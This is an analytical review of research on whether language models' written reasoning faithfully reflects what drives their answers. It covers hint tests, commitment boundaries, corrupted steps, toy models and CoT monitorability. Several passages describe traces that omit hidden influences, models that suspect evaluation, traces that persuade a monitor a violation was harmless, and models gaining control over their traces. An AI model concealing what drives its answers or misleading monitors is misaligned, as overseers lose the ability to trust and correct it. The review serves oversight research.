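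In a hint test, experimenters ask a large model the same question with and without a hint and compare the answers to see what the hint did. This brings them closer to knowing the cause of an answer than most studies of large models do. But the hint is the only cause they know, so they still can't tell why the model gave its original answer or whether the rest of the trace is accurate.

Planted hints may not reflect ordinary use, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions without them. They asked models to compare two things in both directions, for example whether one river is longer than a second, and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that repeatedly answers yes to both questions can't have reached both answers through an honest comparison, yet the traces argued for each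 answer with plausible facts. These contradictions appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 25% and 39% from the hint tests, even though they look far better, because the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hidden influence had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including those a model could answer from the lengths of the two rivers without relying on a preference for "yes". So 0.04% estimates how often this particular bias decides an answer, and we can't infer from it that Claude would disclose the bias when it does.

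### What an unmentioned hint does to the trace

Suppose someone asks which planet has the shortest day and adds that a professor thinks it is Saturn. The model writes that Jupiter and Saturn both turn in about ten hours, says a little more about Saturn and answers Saturn. The correct answer is Jupiter, whose day is about half an hour shorter. The trace doesn't mention the professor. The model's answer may have been fixed before it wrote anything, in which case the comparison had no effect on it. Or the professor's opinion may have slightly changed each sentence, and these sentences led the model to Saturn.

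Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for the second account in the LessWrong post *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*. They took traces that models had written under the influence of a hint the traces didn't mention, cut them off at different points, and had the model continue each one many times from a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, its influence must have reached the answer through the trace.

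This is good evidence that the reasoning isn't pure decoration, at least in those traces, but it doesn't rule out a direct effect of the hint in the original prompt. A model could write a biased argument and also copy the professor's answer. The result also doesn't show that the trace is an honest account, because a reader learns which considerations led to Saturn but not why the model picked them. The model that worked backwards from the professor's 52 to "7 × 8 = 58" would pass the same test.

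Zaman and Srivastava reach a similar conclusion by estimating how much of a hint's effect passes through the written steps. They find that a hint can influence the steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures, as Exame also reports. The measures therefore give conflicting results, but this doesn't establish which one is right. The other measures mostly test whether a model relies on its written steps, and a model can rely heavily on a biased argument.

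They also found that the hint appears much more often if one looks at several traces for the same question. Their measure, faithful@k, asks whether at least one of $k$ sampled traces mentions the hint, and in some settings it reached 90%. A high value of this measure is compatible with a low rate of disclosure. If each trace independently mentions the hint with probability 0.25, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

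$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$$

This may be useful to an auditor who can sample eight traces, but someone with only one trace, from an action the model has already taken, still has a 75% chance of not seeing the hint.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A hint such as a professor's opinion is so easy to follow that the model doesn't need to write anything about it. METR therefore used hints that took several calculations to turn into an answer, and models that used them almost always wrote the calculations out. Emmons and colleagues had found the same contrast, and Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports it in eleven models. All of them readily followed simple hints, but had to write out their reasoning when a hint required computation.

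The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kind of influence matters. Hint tests show that the trace may not mention a simple influence, and the harder hints show that a model has difficulty leaving out a long calculation. METR's result is reassuring about complicated plans. But a preference for a certain answer, or for pleasing the user, takes no more computation than following a hint about a professor's opinion, so the trace may not mention it either.

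Researchers at OpenAI go further in *Monitoring Monitorability*, arguing that for most practical purposes nobody needs to establish faithfulness. They focus instead on monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a reasonable aim for an overseer, who can measure it without knowing how the model computes. But a trace that helps an observer detect one kind of misbehaviour may mislead them about another. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the log of actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI has not explained the difference or stated how many logs the comparison included, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a plausible justification in the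 trace may well persuade a monitor that a violation was harmless.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that a situation is artificial. Exame reports that six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding agent Codex. The rate of disclosure in an experiment with planted hints could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary use.

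### Where the answer settles

Hint tests treat the trace as a unit, but reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and some sentences may matter more than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in the trace where the answer stops changing. They tested the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI), Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it (Google) on problems from MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

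They cut each trace off after every sentence, forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence in that answer. A trace of 100 sentences gives 101 forced answers, including one without any trace. They excluded traces for problems that the model could solve immediately, and traces that raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

A forced answer counts as no guess if the model's confidence is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it counts as the final guess if it matches the answer the model eventually gives, and as a temporary guess if it doesn't. The threshold is halfway between the model's confidence without a trace and its confidence with the whole trace, so it would be 0.6 for a model whose confidence goes from 0.3 to 0.9.

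Confidence usually rose in one jump. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces the largest increase the commitment boundary. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. They call the remaining text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without influencing it. Much of this text consists of doubts and rechecks, which look like deliberation.

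For gpt-oss-20b on AIME problems, they also changed a share of the numbers by up to 5, either before or after the boundary:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is not quite fair. When the experimenters changed numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no intact copy of the result, but when they changed numbers after the boundary, they left the first part intact. Changing numbers in the first part while keeping the later text would show whether the model can recover the answer from that text.

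The last column also casts doubt on the word "epiphenomenal". The intact first part was enough to produce the original answer, but changing half of the later numbers changed the model's answer in 28% of runs. So the model does use the later text. Deleting it makes no difference because it repeats what the earlier text established, but false numbers in it can override the earlier result.

The rechecks also matter more than they appear to. Suppose a model reaches 50, checks the calculation and gets 50 again. The check counts as epiphenomenal because it didn't change the answer. If it had found a mistake and led to 48, the 50 would have been a temporary guess and the boundary would most likely have come later. The text after the boundary therefore consists mainly of checks that passed, and these don't show whether a failed check would have changed the answer.

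Revision clearly does happen before the boundary. In a good proportion of the MATH-500 traces by gpt-oss-20b, the model made one or more guesses, with an average confidence of 0.69, and later abandoned them. These traces were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens against 306). The temporary guesses were also not random, since when the model solved the same problem twice, the two sets of guesses had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means nothing in common.

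Probes could detect the boundary from the model's internal vectors. When the experimenters stopped each trace once a probe had predicted five times in a row that the guess was final, gpt-oss-20b kept 98% of its accuracy on MATH-500 and wrote 26% fewer tokens. The vectors therefore contain some information about whether a guess will last, though the probes' training labels came from the same forced answers.

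Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer is itself an intervention. It shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, but not whether the model would have kept deliberating. In many mathematics traces, the boundary may be the first sentence that states the result. The truncated AIME traces studied by He and colleagues suggest the same, because accuracy rose roughly in step with the share of kept parts that already contained the answer.

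### Difficulty and reliance

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked when a false step leads a model to a false answer. They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard. For questions that the model had answered correctly with at least three written steps, they changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

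The model could then ignore the change and continue correctly, point out the error and fix it, or give a wrong answer. The table shows how often the answer was wrong, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the same tasks in brackets.

| Tasks | Gemma | Llama | Distilled DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
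| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, a false step caused more wrong answers on tasks that the model found harder. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that a model starts to rely on its trace as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do.

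However, the type of change differed between tasks. On GSM8K the changes replaced numbers or operators, and on other tasks they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore also tested the missing combinations of change and task on Gemma. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and 64.5% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. Misleading text led to wrong answers in 6.5% and 18.6%, respectively.

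They attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of change. This is hard to reconcile with those four figures, since moving to harder arithmetic added 61 percentage points for changed numbers but only 12 for misleading text. They also rank the arithmetic problems as the hardest level, although misleading text caused fewer errors there than on MMLU. Difficulty clearly matters, but so does whether the changed step is part of the calculation, as it nearly always is in a toy model of arithmetic.

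A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the false step, because on a hard problem any disturbance might make it fail. Jia and Mu checked this by counting how often words from the inserted text reappeared in the continuation, and found that they reappeared more often before wrong answers. This supports their interpretation on average, but it can't show what answer a particular false step implies, as a generator can.

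The labels add further uncertainty. Two people judged a random sample of continuations and found that the false step had led to a wrong answer in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The tasks stayed in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. Separating ignoring an error from fixing it was even harder. Jia and Mu had a language model decide this for every continuation without a wrong answer, using four differently worded instructions, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. A program with the rules of the task could check whether an answer is right, but even a generator doesn't define when a model has noticed an error.

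The distilled DeepSeek model rarely followed false steps, although its ordinary accuracy was low. Jia and Mu attribute this resistance to reinforcement learning, which they say gave the model a habit of checking. But DeepSeek trained its distilled models to imitate text that R1 had written, so any such habit must have come from R1's traces. A simpler explanation may be that the model had already worked through the problem once, because for this model the experimenters changed steps in the solution it writes after its thinking section.

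Jia and Mu see a dilemma for monitoring. They say that on easy tasks the trace contains no information about what drives the answer, and that on hard tasks the model follows an error before a monitor can step in. The claim about hard tasks seems too pessimistic, because a monitor can usually read a finished trace before anyone acts on the answer. The claim about easy tasks is also too strong because, as Jia and Mu say, a model that ignores a false step may still have written a true account of a calculation it did internally. This was also nostalgebraist's point about easy questions.

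### Confidence after a false step

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer, because a model's confidence can drop while its answer stays the same. They changed one step and deleted the rest, as Jia and Mu did, but made the model answer immediately.

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. The margin $LD$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one, divided by a constant $S$ that reflects how widely the model's logits spread. The measure is the percentage of the margin that the false step removes:

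$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, meaning the model became more confident of the right answer after the damage. Ye, Wong and colleagues credit $S$ with making different models comparable, but $S$ divides every term of the fraction and so cancels out. Only the division by the undamaged margin makes the scores comparable.

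They tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct and the same Llama and Gemma models as Jia and Mu on 100 problems from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, Llama and DeepSeek scored above 96, so a false step removed nearly all of their preference for the right answer. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with true-or-false answers, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. Gemma solved 99% of the PrOntoQA problems but scored −52.5, so its confidence evidently did not come from its traces.

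Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed false steps in about 41% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard. The same model can thus depend on its reasoning trace in one task and do better without it in another. A single score for how much a model relies on its trace would average over these cases.

Ye, Wong and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, after which steps contribute little or do harm. They define it as the position where a false step lowers confidence most. On GSM8K this was the fifth of six steps. Only one step came after it, and the last line of such a solution often just restates the result, so the horizon is less informative for traces this short than for long ones.

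The design also makes it hard to compare errors at different steps. If the experimenters change step 2 of 6, the model loses steps 3 to 6 as well, so the drop in confidence reflects both the false step and the missing ones. To isolate the effect of the false step, one would compare the altered reasoning with the original reasoning cut off at the same step.

Scalena and colleagues place the settling point much earlier, in one case after 13% of the trace. This need not conflict with the result from Ye, Wong and colleagues, who studied short solutions by instruction-tuned models. Nearly every line of those solutions moves the calculation forward, while reasoning models go on to recheck their results at length. Scalena and colleagues also found that model family affected the settling point more than task difficulty did. They cite a study by Boppana and colleagues in which difficulty mattered,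 so how model family and difficulty interact is still open.

### Ability without a trace in newer models

If models rely on their traces mainly when a problem is hard for them, more capable models should need traces for fewer problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how monitorability is affected by pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. The researchers measured how well models reason without a trace and how much models can control what their traces look like. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

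Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a trace, and some architecture changes improved this ability further. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower values are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives its logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest models among 2.2 or fewer.

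Better prediction would plausibly strengthen the direct route, because people leave out steps when they write, and a model that learns to predict their text has to work out some of those steps inside its layers. The direct route also developed later in training in Wang and colleagues' small networks, because it reduced the remaining prediction error.

The relation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, because developers lower perplexity with larger networks, more data and new designs, all of which might help directly. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. draganover also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times for each token. Looping would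 raise the model's opaque serial depth, and that increase would come from the architecture even if perplexity fell at the same time.

The trend's consequences for oversight are less clear. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the OpenAI study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor. The magazine also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, so companies have a commercial reason to prefer the stronger one.

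The trend means that a task used in toy-model experiments can stop testing whether a model needs its trace. Even for A5, the problem length at which a trace becomes necessary may grow with each new model.

### What the toy models described so far lack

The toy networks had few influences that their traces could omit. The noisy arithmetic task includes nothing like a professor's opinion, which can change what facts a model considers. Because nothing led these networks to leave an influence out of their traces, they can't be used to measure how often models do so.

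The permutation and iGSM traces state each value about once, so changing a value usually removes its only written copy. A real reasoning model may state its result early and repeat it while checking, so editing one copy leaves the others in place. Edits that work well in a toy model can therefore underestimate how much a real model relies on its written reasoning.

Most of the toy formats also don't allow the model to revise earlier steps. Wang and colleagues' network could become uncertain about a wrong step but could not correct it. The A* logs include dead ends, but these are legal search steps, not errors that the model later retracts. The CountDown model rejected its own attempts, but it was a pretrained language model, and its attempts were all of one kind.

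Prior knowledge gives a real model another source for its answer. The question may have been in its training data, or the model may have learned the relevant fact or a bias toward one option. A network trained from scratch on iGSM learns that an ileum is an organ, but it has to calculate the number of ilea because that changes from problem to problem. On MMLU, a model can answer correctly despite a false step in its trace because it learned the answer in training, and replacing the trace does not remove that knowledge.

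Some toy networks had several routes to the answer. Wang and colleagues' networks shifted during training from using the written step to using the question, and Zhang, Du and colleagues found a detour through the positions of the trace. In real models, the route seems to vary between problems even with the same weights. Gemma almost always ignored a false number in easy word problems, but answered wrongly nearly two thirds of the time after one in harder arithmetic.

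## Direct comparisons of toy and large models

Researchers mostly compare toy models with large ones informally, by pointing out that they behave alike. A direct comparison gives both the same task or makes the same change to their traces. Some of these studies fine-tune a large pretrained model on the output of a synthetic generator, which tests whether size changes what a model learns from it. Others give generated problems to a model that already reasons in ordinary language and let it write its own trace. The second kind of study gives better evidence about the traces that auditors want to read, but it is rarer.

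### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that written reasoning imitates patterns from the training data and breaks down on unfamiliar problems. The paper first appeared in 2025 and has been disputed since.

The DataAlchemy generator changes short strings of letters. The operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. For the question "APPL F1 F2", the reference trace is "NCCY F2", which is the result of F1 followed by the remaining operation. The answer is CCYN.

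Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on three kinds of unfamiliar problem. Some had new operations, combinations or letters, some had a different length, and some had a damaged format. The table shows how often the whole output was right when the test question asked for F1 twice.

| Pairs of operations in training | Trace and answer both right |
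|---|---|
| F1 F1 | 100% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 only | 0% |
| F2 F2 only | 0% |

Changing the length had an equally drastic effect. Networks trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and networks trained on two operations failed with one or three. Inserting a meaningless token into the question also hurt performance a lot, especially when the token was placed among the letters and operations.

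In the three pairs used for training in the second row of the table, F1 in first place is always followed by F2. A network that simply assumes F2 will follow F1 therefore makes no mistakes in training. This weakens what looks like the strongest evidence in the table, where the network had practised both operations and seen three of the four possible pairs. Wang and colleagues' error-free arithmetic has the same problem, because it is consistent with both stepwise and skip-step reasoning.

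The results fit this habit closely. In one published failure, a network trained only on F1 F2 receives "HUSP F1 F1", writes "UHFC F2", and then answers HFCU. The letters UHFC are right but the label F2 is wrong, and applying F2 to UHFC does give HFCU.

The habit also accounts for the 0.01%. Doing F1 and then F2 gives the same result as doing F1 twice only for strings like ANAN, in which the letters alternate between two that are 13 places apart. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible ones, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported figure. (With a third operation that reverses the string, the results were less regular. In one test the letters of the first step were right only 6.66% of the time, so the habit doesn't explain every failure.)

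### Invalid traces that may be accurate

Networks trained to replace letters and then move them (F1 F2) were tested on the reverse order (F2 F1). Their answers were 100% correct and their traces 0% correct. The answers could be right because the two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues call these traces unfaithful. The traces are invalid, since they apply the operations in the wrong order, but if the network did replace the letters first and then move them, the trace accurately describes what it did.

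Another printed failure also suggests that the network works step by step. A network that had only seen questions with the letters A to M was given "NNNQ F2 F1". It wrote AACE as its intermediate step, which is wrong, and then answered NNPR, which is F1 applied to AACE.

A third example suggests the opposite. A network trained on four-letter strings was given "IGLLQ F1 F2", wrote only TYY as its intermediate step and answered TYYV. F1 turns the I in the question into V, but the written step contains no V. Unless the printed example is missing a letter, the network got the V from the question or from its internal vectors.

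Three examples are too few to show how often either thing happens. A short program could measure this by applying the written operation to the written letters in every output and comparing the result with the answer. The published scores instead compare the output with the reference trace, so they measure validity and accuracy.

### How much the failures show

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a tiny portion of the unseen data (a ratio of 0.00015) was enough for a network to start handling new pairs. They call this a patch that slightly widens the familiar range. But a network that needs so few examples must already have most of the skill, and may only have to unlearn a rule about what follows F1. Both descriptions fit the result, and testing the patched network on more unseen combinations would help decide between them.

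They also offer a theorem, according to which the probability of a correct trace falls exponentially once a task's novelty passes a threshold $\tau$. The proof assumes that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, so the exponential decline is built in. The threshold in the proof is

$$\tau = \frac{\ln \pi_0}{\kappa}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the accuracy on familiar problems and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Since $\pi_0$ is at most 1, $\tau$ is at most 0, and the formula describes a decline that starts immediately.

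Other toy models did much better on unfamiliar problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues' networks were trained on starting points within four steps of the end of a chain, but could follow chains of up to eleven steps. Their training problems varied in length, while Zhao and colleagues kept the length fixed. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training text in a way that exposed the network to several lengths, it handled new lengths better. So the failures seem to depend on how narrow the training data is, and pretrained language models learn from far more varied text.

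### The objection from size and language

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the model, which he puts at about 600,000 parameters, is too small. He argues that models only recently became capable enough to reason at all, so results from a tiny network won't generalise to one with billions of parameters.

Goedecke also argues that the letter task is computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning models choose between approaches, and their traces often contain phrases like "wait, what if we tried". A network that applies F1 then F2 has no approaches to choose between and no way to notice a mistake. He adds that people also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field, so such failures can't distinguish real reasoning from fake.

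The complaint about human reasoning matters little for faithfulness, because a trace can be an accurate account of bad reasoning. The lack of revisions matters more, because if a model never goes back on a step, an experimenter can't find out whether its written doubts affect the answer. Still, the rigid format lets a program check every step, and moving to richer tasks would make that harder, a drawback Goedecke doesn't discuss.

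The later version of the paper goes some way towards meeting the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models on data from the same generator and found nearly the same failures:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Entirely new operations | 0% | 0% |
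| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09% | 0.22% |

Zhao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that their findings hold for real language models. It shows that a network with thousands of times more parameters can learn the same narrow behavior from the same narrow data. But fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about 3 million in all, each in the same two-operation format. After that much repetition, the models may well have stopped using what they had learned before fine-tuning.

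The result was different on a comparable task when a model was given an ordinary prompt and no fine-tuning. The largest Qwen3 model that He and colleagues tested correctly combined four rotations from A5 in 62% of problems, although it is very unlikely to have been trained on these particular lists. It still had trouble with longer lists, but the total failure on new combinations seems to come from the fine-tuning.

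The test at scale therefore addresses Goedecke's point about size better than his point about language, because the fine-tuned models also produced strings of letters, with no opportunity to write "wait".

### Damaged traces in fine-tuning

The maze and word-problem experiments showed that small networks can learn to answer correctly while writing invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues report that Bhambri and colleagues (2026) found the same combination in question answering, so it isn't confined to formal puzzles. These findings concern whether the traces are valid and don't establish what the models used to reach their answers.

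Mild damage to the training traces also has little effect on accuracy in both small and pretrained models. Shuffling 10% of the sentences in iGSM traces hardly changed a small network's accuracy, and the pretrained models that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on damaged solutions lost only a few percentage points.

The effects of severely damaged traces are harder to compare, because a pretrained model can already do much of the task. When a small network trained on swapped traces solves a problem, it must have learned how from the question–answer pairs in that training set. A pretrained model might have learned how in earlier training, and the swapped traces might only have taught it to produce different text before the answer. High accuracy after training on wrong traces is therefore even weaker evidence about the role of traces in a pretrained model than in a toy model.

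The toy model also lets researchers control for the length of the trace. Puduppully and colleagues trained one network on swapped traces that had the same number of operations as the correct ones. Its accuracy on problems with 15 operations was 19.2%, compared with 19.9% for traces of random length. Both scores are close to that of a constant guess, so irrelevant text of the right length did not help with long problems. To repeat this test on a pretrained model, researchers would first have to measure how many of the problems it could already solve.

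### Addition at three stages of training

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gives a pretrained model a synthetic task, adding numbers with two, four or six digits, without fine-tuning the model on it. A program computes the correct digit and carry in every column, while the model writes its trace in its own words.

The model is the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints saved at successive stages of training. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) checkpoint was trained to imitate example responses. The DPO (direct preference optimisation) checkpoint was also trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The final checkpoint was then trained by reinforcement learning with answers that a program can verify.

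Most of the problems did not require a trace. Among problems where the model finished its response both with and without written steps, accuracy was as follows:

| Checkpoint | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| DPO | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final checkpoint's gain was statistically significant, and Dalton could not show that it was larger than the SFT checkpoint's gain. The rows also cover different problems. The final checkpoint often kept generating text until it reached the length limit, and the comparison includes only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems.

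### Replaying traces from another checkpoint

Dalton then tested writing a trace separately from using one. Two checkpoints each wrote traces for 100 problems, 64 with two-digit and 36 with four-digit numbers. Each checkpoint then received either its own trace or the other's, cut off just before the final answer, and completed it.

| Trace supplied | Accuracy of the writer | SFT checkpoint answers | Final checkpoint answers |
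|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99% | 98% |
| Written by SFT checkpoint | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| Written by final checkpoint | 97% | 96% | 95% |

Both readers did about as well as the writer of the trace, and neither did better with the trace than without it. The final checkpoint wrote better traces, but Dalton found no reliable sign that training had changed how much it used them. Measuring only a model's accuracy with its own trace would not separate its ability to write good traces from its ability to use them.

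The most informative cases are the ten problems on which the SFT checkpoint produced a wrong trace. Both checkpoints solved all ten when they answered immediately. When given the wrong trace, the SFT checkpoint repeated the trace's wrong answer on all ten problems, while the final checkpoint repeated it on seven and answered three correctly.

This shows that a model trained on human text can rely on a reasoning trace it doesn't need. He and colleagues had found the same in toy networks, which could not add modulo 60 without their traces, although similar networks needed no trace. Olmo's result is more striking in one respect, because the same weights produced the right answer immediately and then replaced it with a wrong one.

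The errors are also natural, and the SFT checkpoint was continuing its own text, so nostalgebraist's objection to inserted mistakes doesn't apply to it. The failure is hard to attribute to general confusion, because the reader repeated the exact wrong number and confusion would usually produce a different one.

Dalton leaves open whether the models that read a wrong trace calculated from it, checked their answers against it or extracted a number. A complete trace may already contain the wrong total, so the models may simply have copied it. Replacing the last stated total while keeping the column results would help to distinguish these explanations.

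The difference between ten and seven is too small to show that reinforcement learning made the model more resistant to copying. The two checkpoints differed on three problems, all in the same direction. If both were equally prone to copying, that would happen a quarter of the time.

By contrast, a false step in Gemma's solutions to easy word problems rarely led to a wrong answer. The two results are compatible because Jia and Mu let Gemma continue from the false step and correct itself, whereas Olmo received a finished derivation and only had to write its conclusion.

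### A partial trace can be worse than none

Dalton also cut off the replayed traces two-thirds of the way through and asked for an answer. Accuracy was between 17% and 22% for every combination of writer and reader, although the same models had scored 98% or 99% with no trace.

The last third of the trace can't contain necessary work on these problems, since the models didn't need a trace to solve them, but someone who saw only the partial and complete traces would probably conclude that it does. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation biases the model towards intermediate numbers, even if the model still has the information needed for the right answer.

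This affects every method that cuts off a trace and forces an answer, including the search for a commitment boundary by Scalena and colleagues. They excluded problems that the model could solve immediately, which avoids the worst of the difficulty. But a sharp rise in confidence may still partly reflect the model recovering from a disturbance that the unfinished text caused. Testing the model without a trace is a simple way to detect this on easy problems, but it provides little information on hard ones, where accuracy without a trace is low anyway.

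### Known carries and unknown mechanisms

In small networks, researchers have located the attention heads and neurons that combine a written state with the next input. Dalton looked for the carry in Olmo's internal vectors and had much less success.

At the end of the question, probes predicted the carry entering a column with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, their accuracy was only 57% to 61%. Shifting the vectors along the direction found by a probe did not make the model prefer the answer with the changed carry.

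Two stronger interventions also failed. The first exchanged a learned part of a vector between two problems with different carries. It produced the predicted answer for 1.6% of 64 test pairs with the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% with the final checkpoint. The second directly replaced the vectors of eight consecutive tokens and never produced the complete predicted answer.

These failures don't show that Olmo ignores carries. The carry might be spread over more tokens and layers than the interventions reached, or the model might add in a way that has no separate carry. The generator supplies the value a textbook method would use, but doesn't show which method an ordinary pretrained model has learned.

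Interventions on the written trace worked better. Dalton prevented the model from attending to the statement that used a carry, and this disrupted later digits no more than blocking a random statement. For the final checkpoint, blocking the preceding statement as well, usually the one that worked out the carry, disrupted the relevant digit more than blocking a random pair. The model could apparently recover the carry from either place. (Blocking both also disturbed other digits, so the effect isn't specific to the carry.)

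In Zhu and colleagues' compact multiplication traces, changing a single carry was enough to redirect the model. But in Olmo's wordier traces, a test that changes one statement at a time could miss the model's dependence on the carry entirely.

### Planting a cause to test the measures

Ideally, researchers would test a measure of faithfulness where the cause of the answer is known before using it on natural traces. They can plant such a cause through training. For example, they could fine-tune a pretrained model to answer C whenever a question contains the word "harbour", then confirm that removing the word changes the answer. For each question where the word decided the answer, they would pair a trace that reports the word's role with one that gives an invented reason. The measure gets a pair right if it scores the accurate trace higher, and guessing would get half of the pairs right.

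The test results depend on how the word affects the answer. In this invented case, the word might act directly, so that the model answers C regardless of what it has written, or it might bias each step so that the steps lead to C. The table shows the results that three common tests would give for a trace that never mentions the word.

| Test | Word acts directly | Word acts through the steps |
|---|---|---|
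| Erase the trace | Answer stays C, so the trace looks unfaithful | Answer may change, so the trace looks faithful |
| Change a decisive step | Answer stays C, so the trace looks unfaithful | Answer changes, so the trace looks faithful |
| Search the trace for the word | Omission found | Omission found |

The first two tests measure reliance. They would do very well on a benchmark whose planted causes all act directly, but would fail on one whose causes act through the steps. The word search finds both omissions, but it would also accept a trace that mentions the harbour in passing, and the researcher has to know what to look for.

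A planted cause can also be a habit with no visible cue. Zhao and colleagues in effect planted one when they left F1 F1 out of the training data, although they weren't testing measures of faithfulness. We know why the network does F2 next, and its trace correctly names that operation. A checker that compares the trace with the question would reject the trace, but a reader could still learn from the label what the network did. Changing the letters written in the trace would show whether the network uses them.

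Dalton's wrong traces allow a similar comparison of measures, because the supplied trace is a known influence on the answer. Switching the SFT checkpoint from SFT traces to better ones raised its accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but the better traces were themselves exactly 7 points more accurate, so complete copying would have produced the same gain. Counting how often the reader repeats a specific wrong answer shows its dependence on the trace much more clearly.

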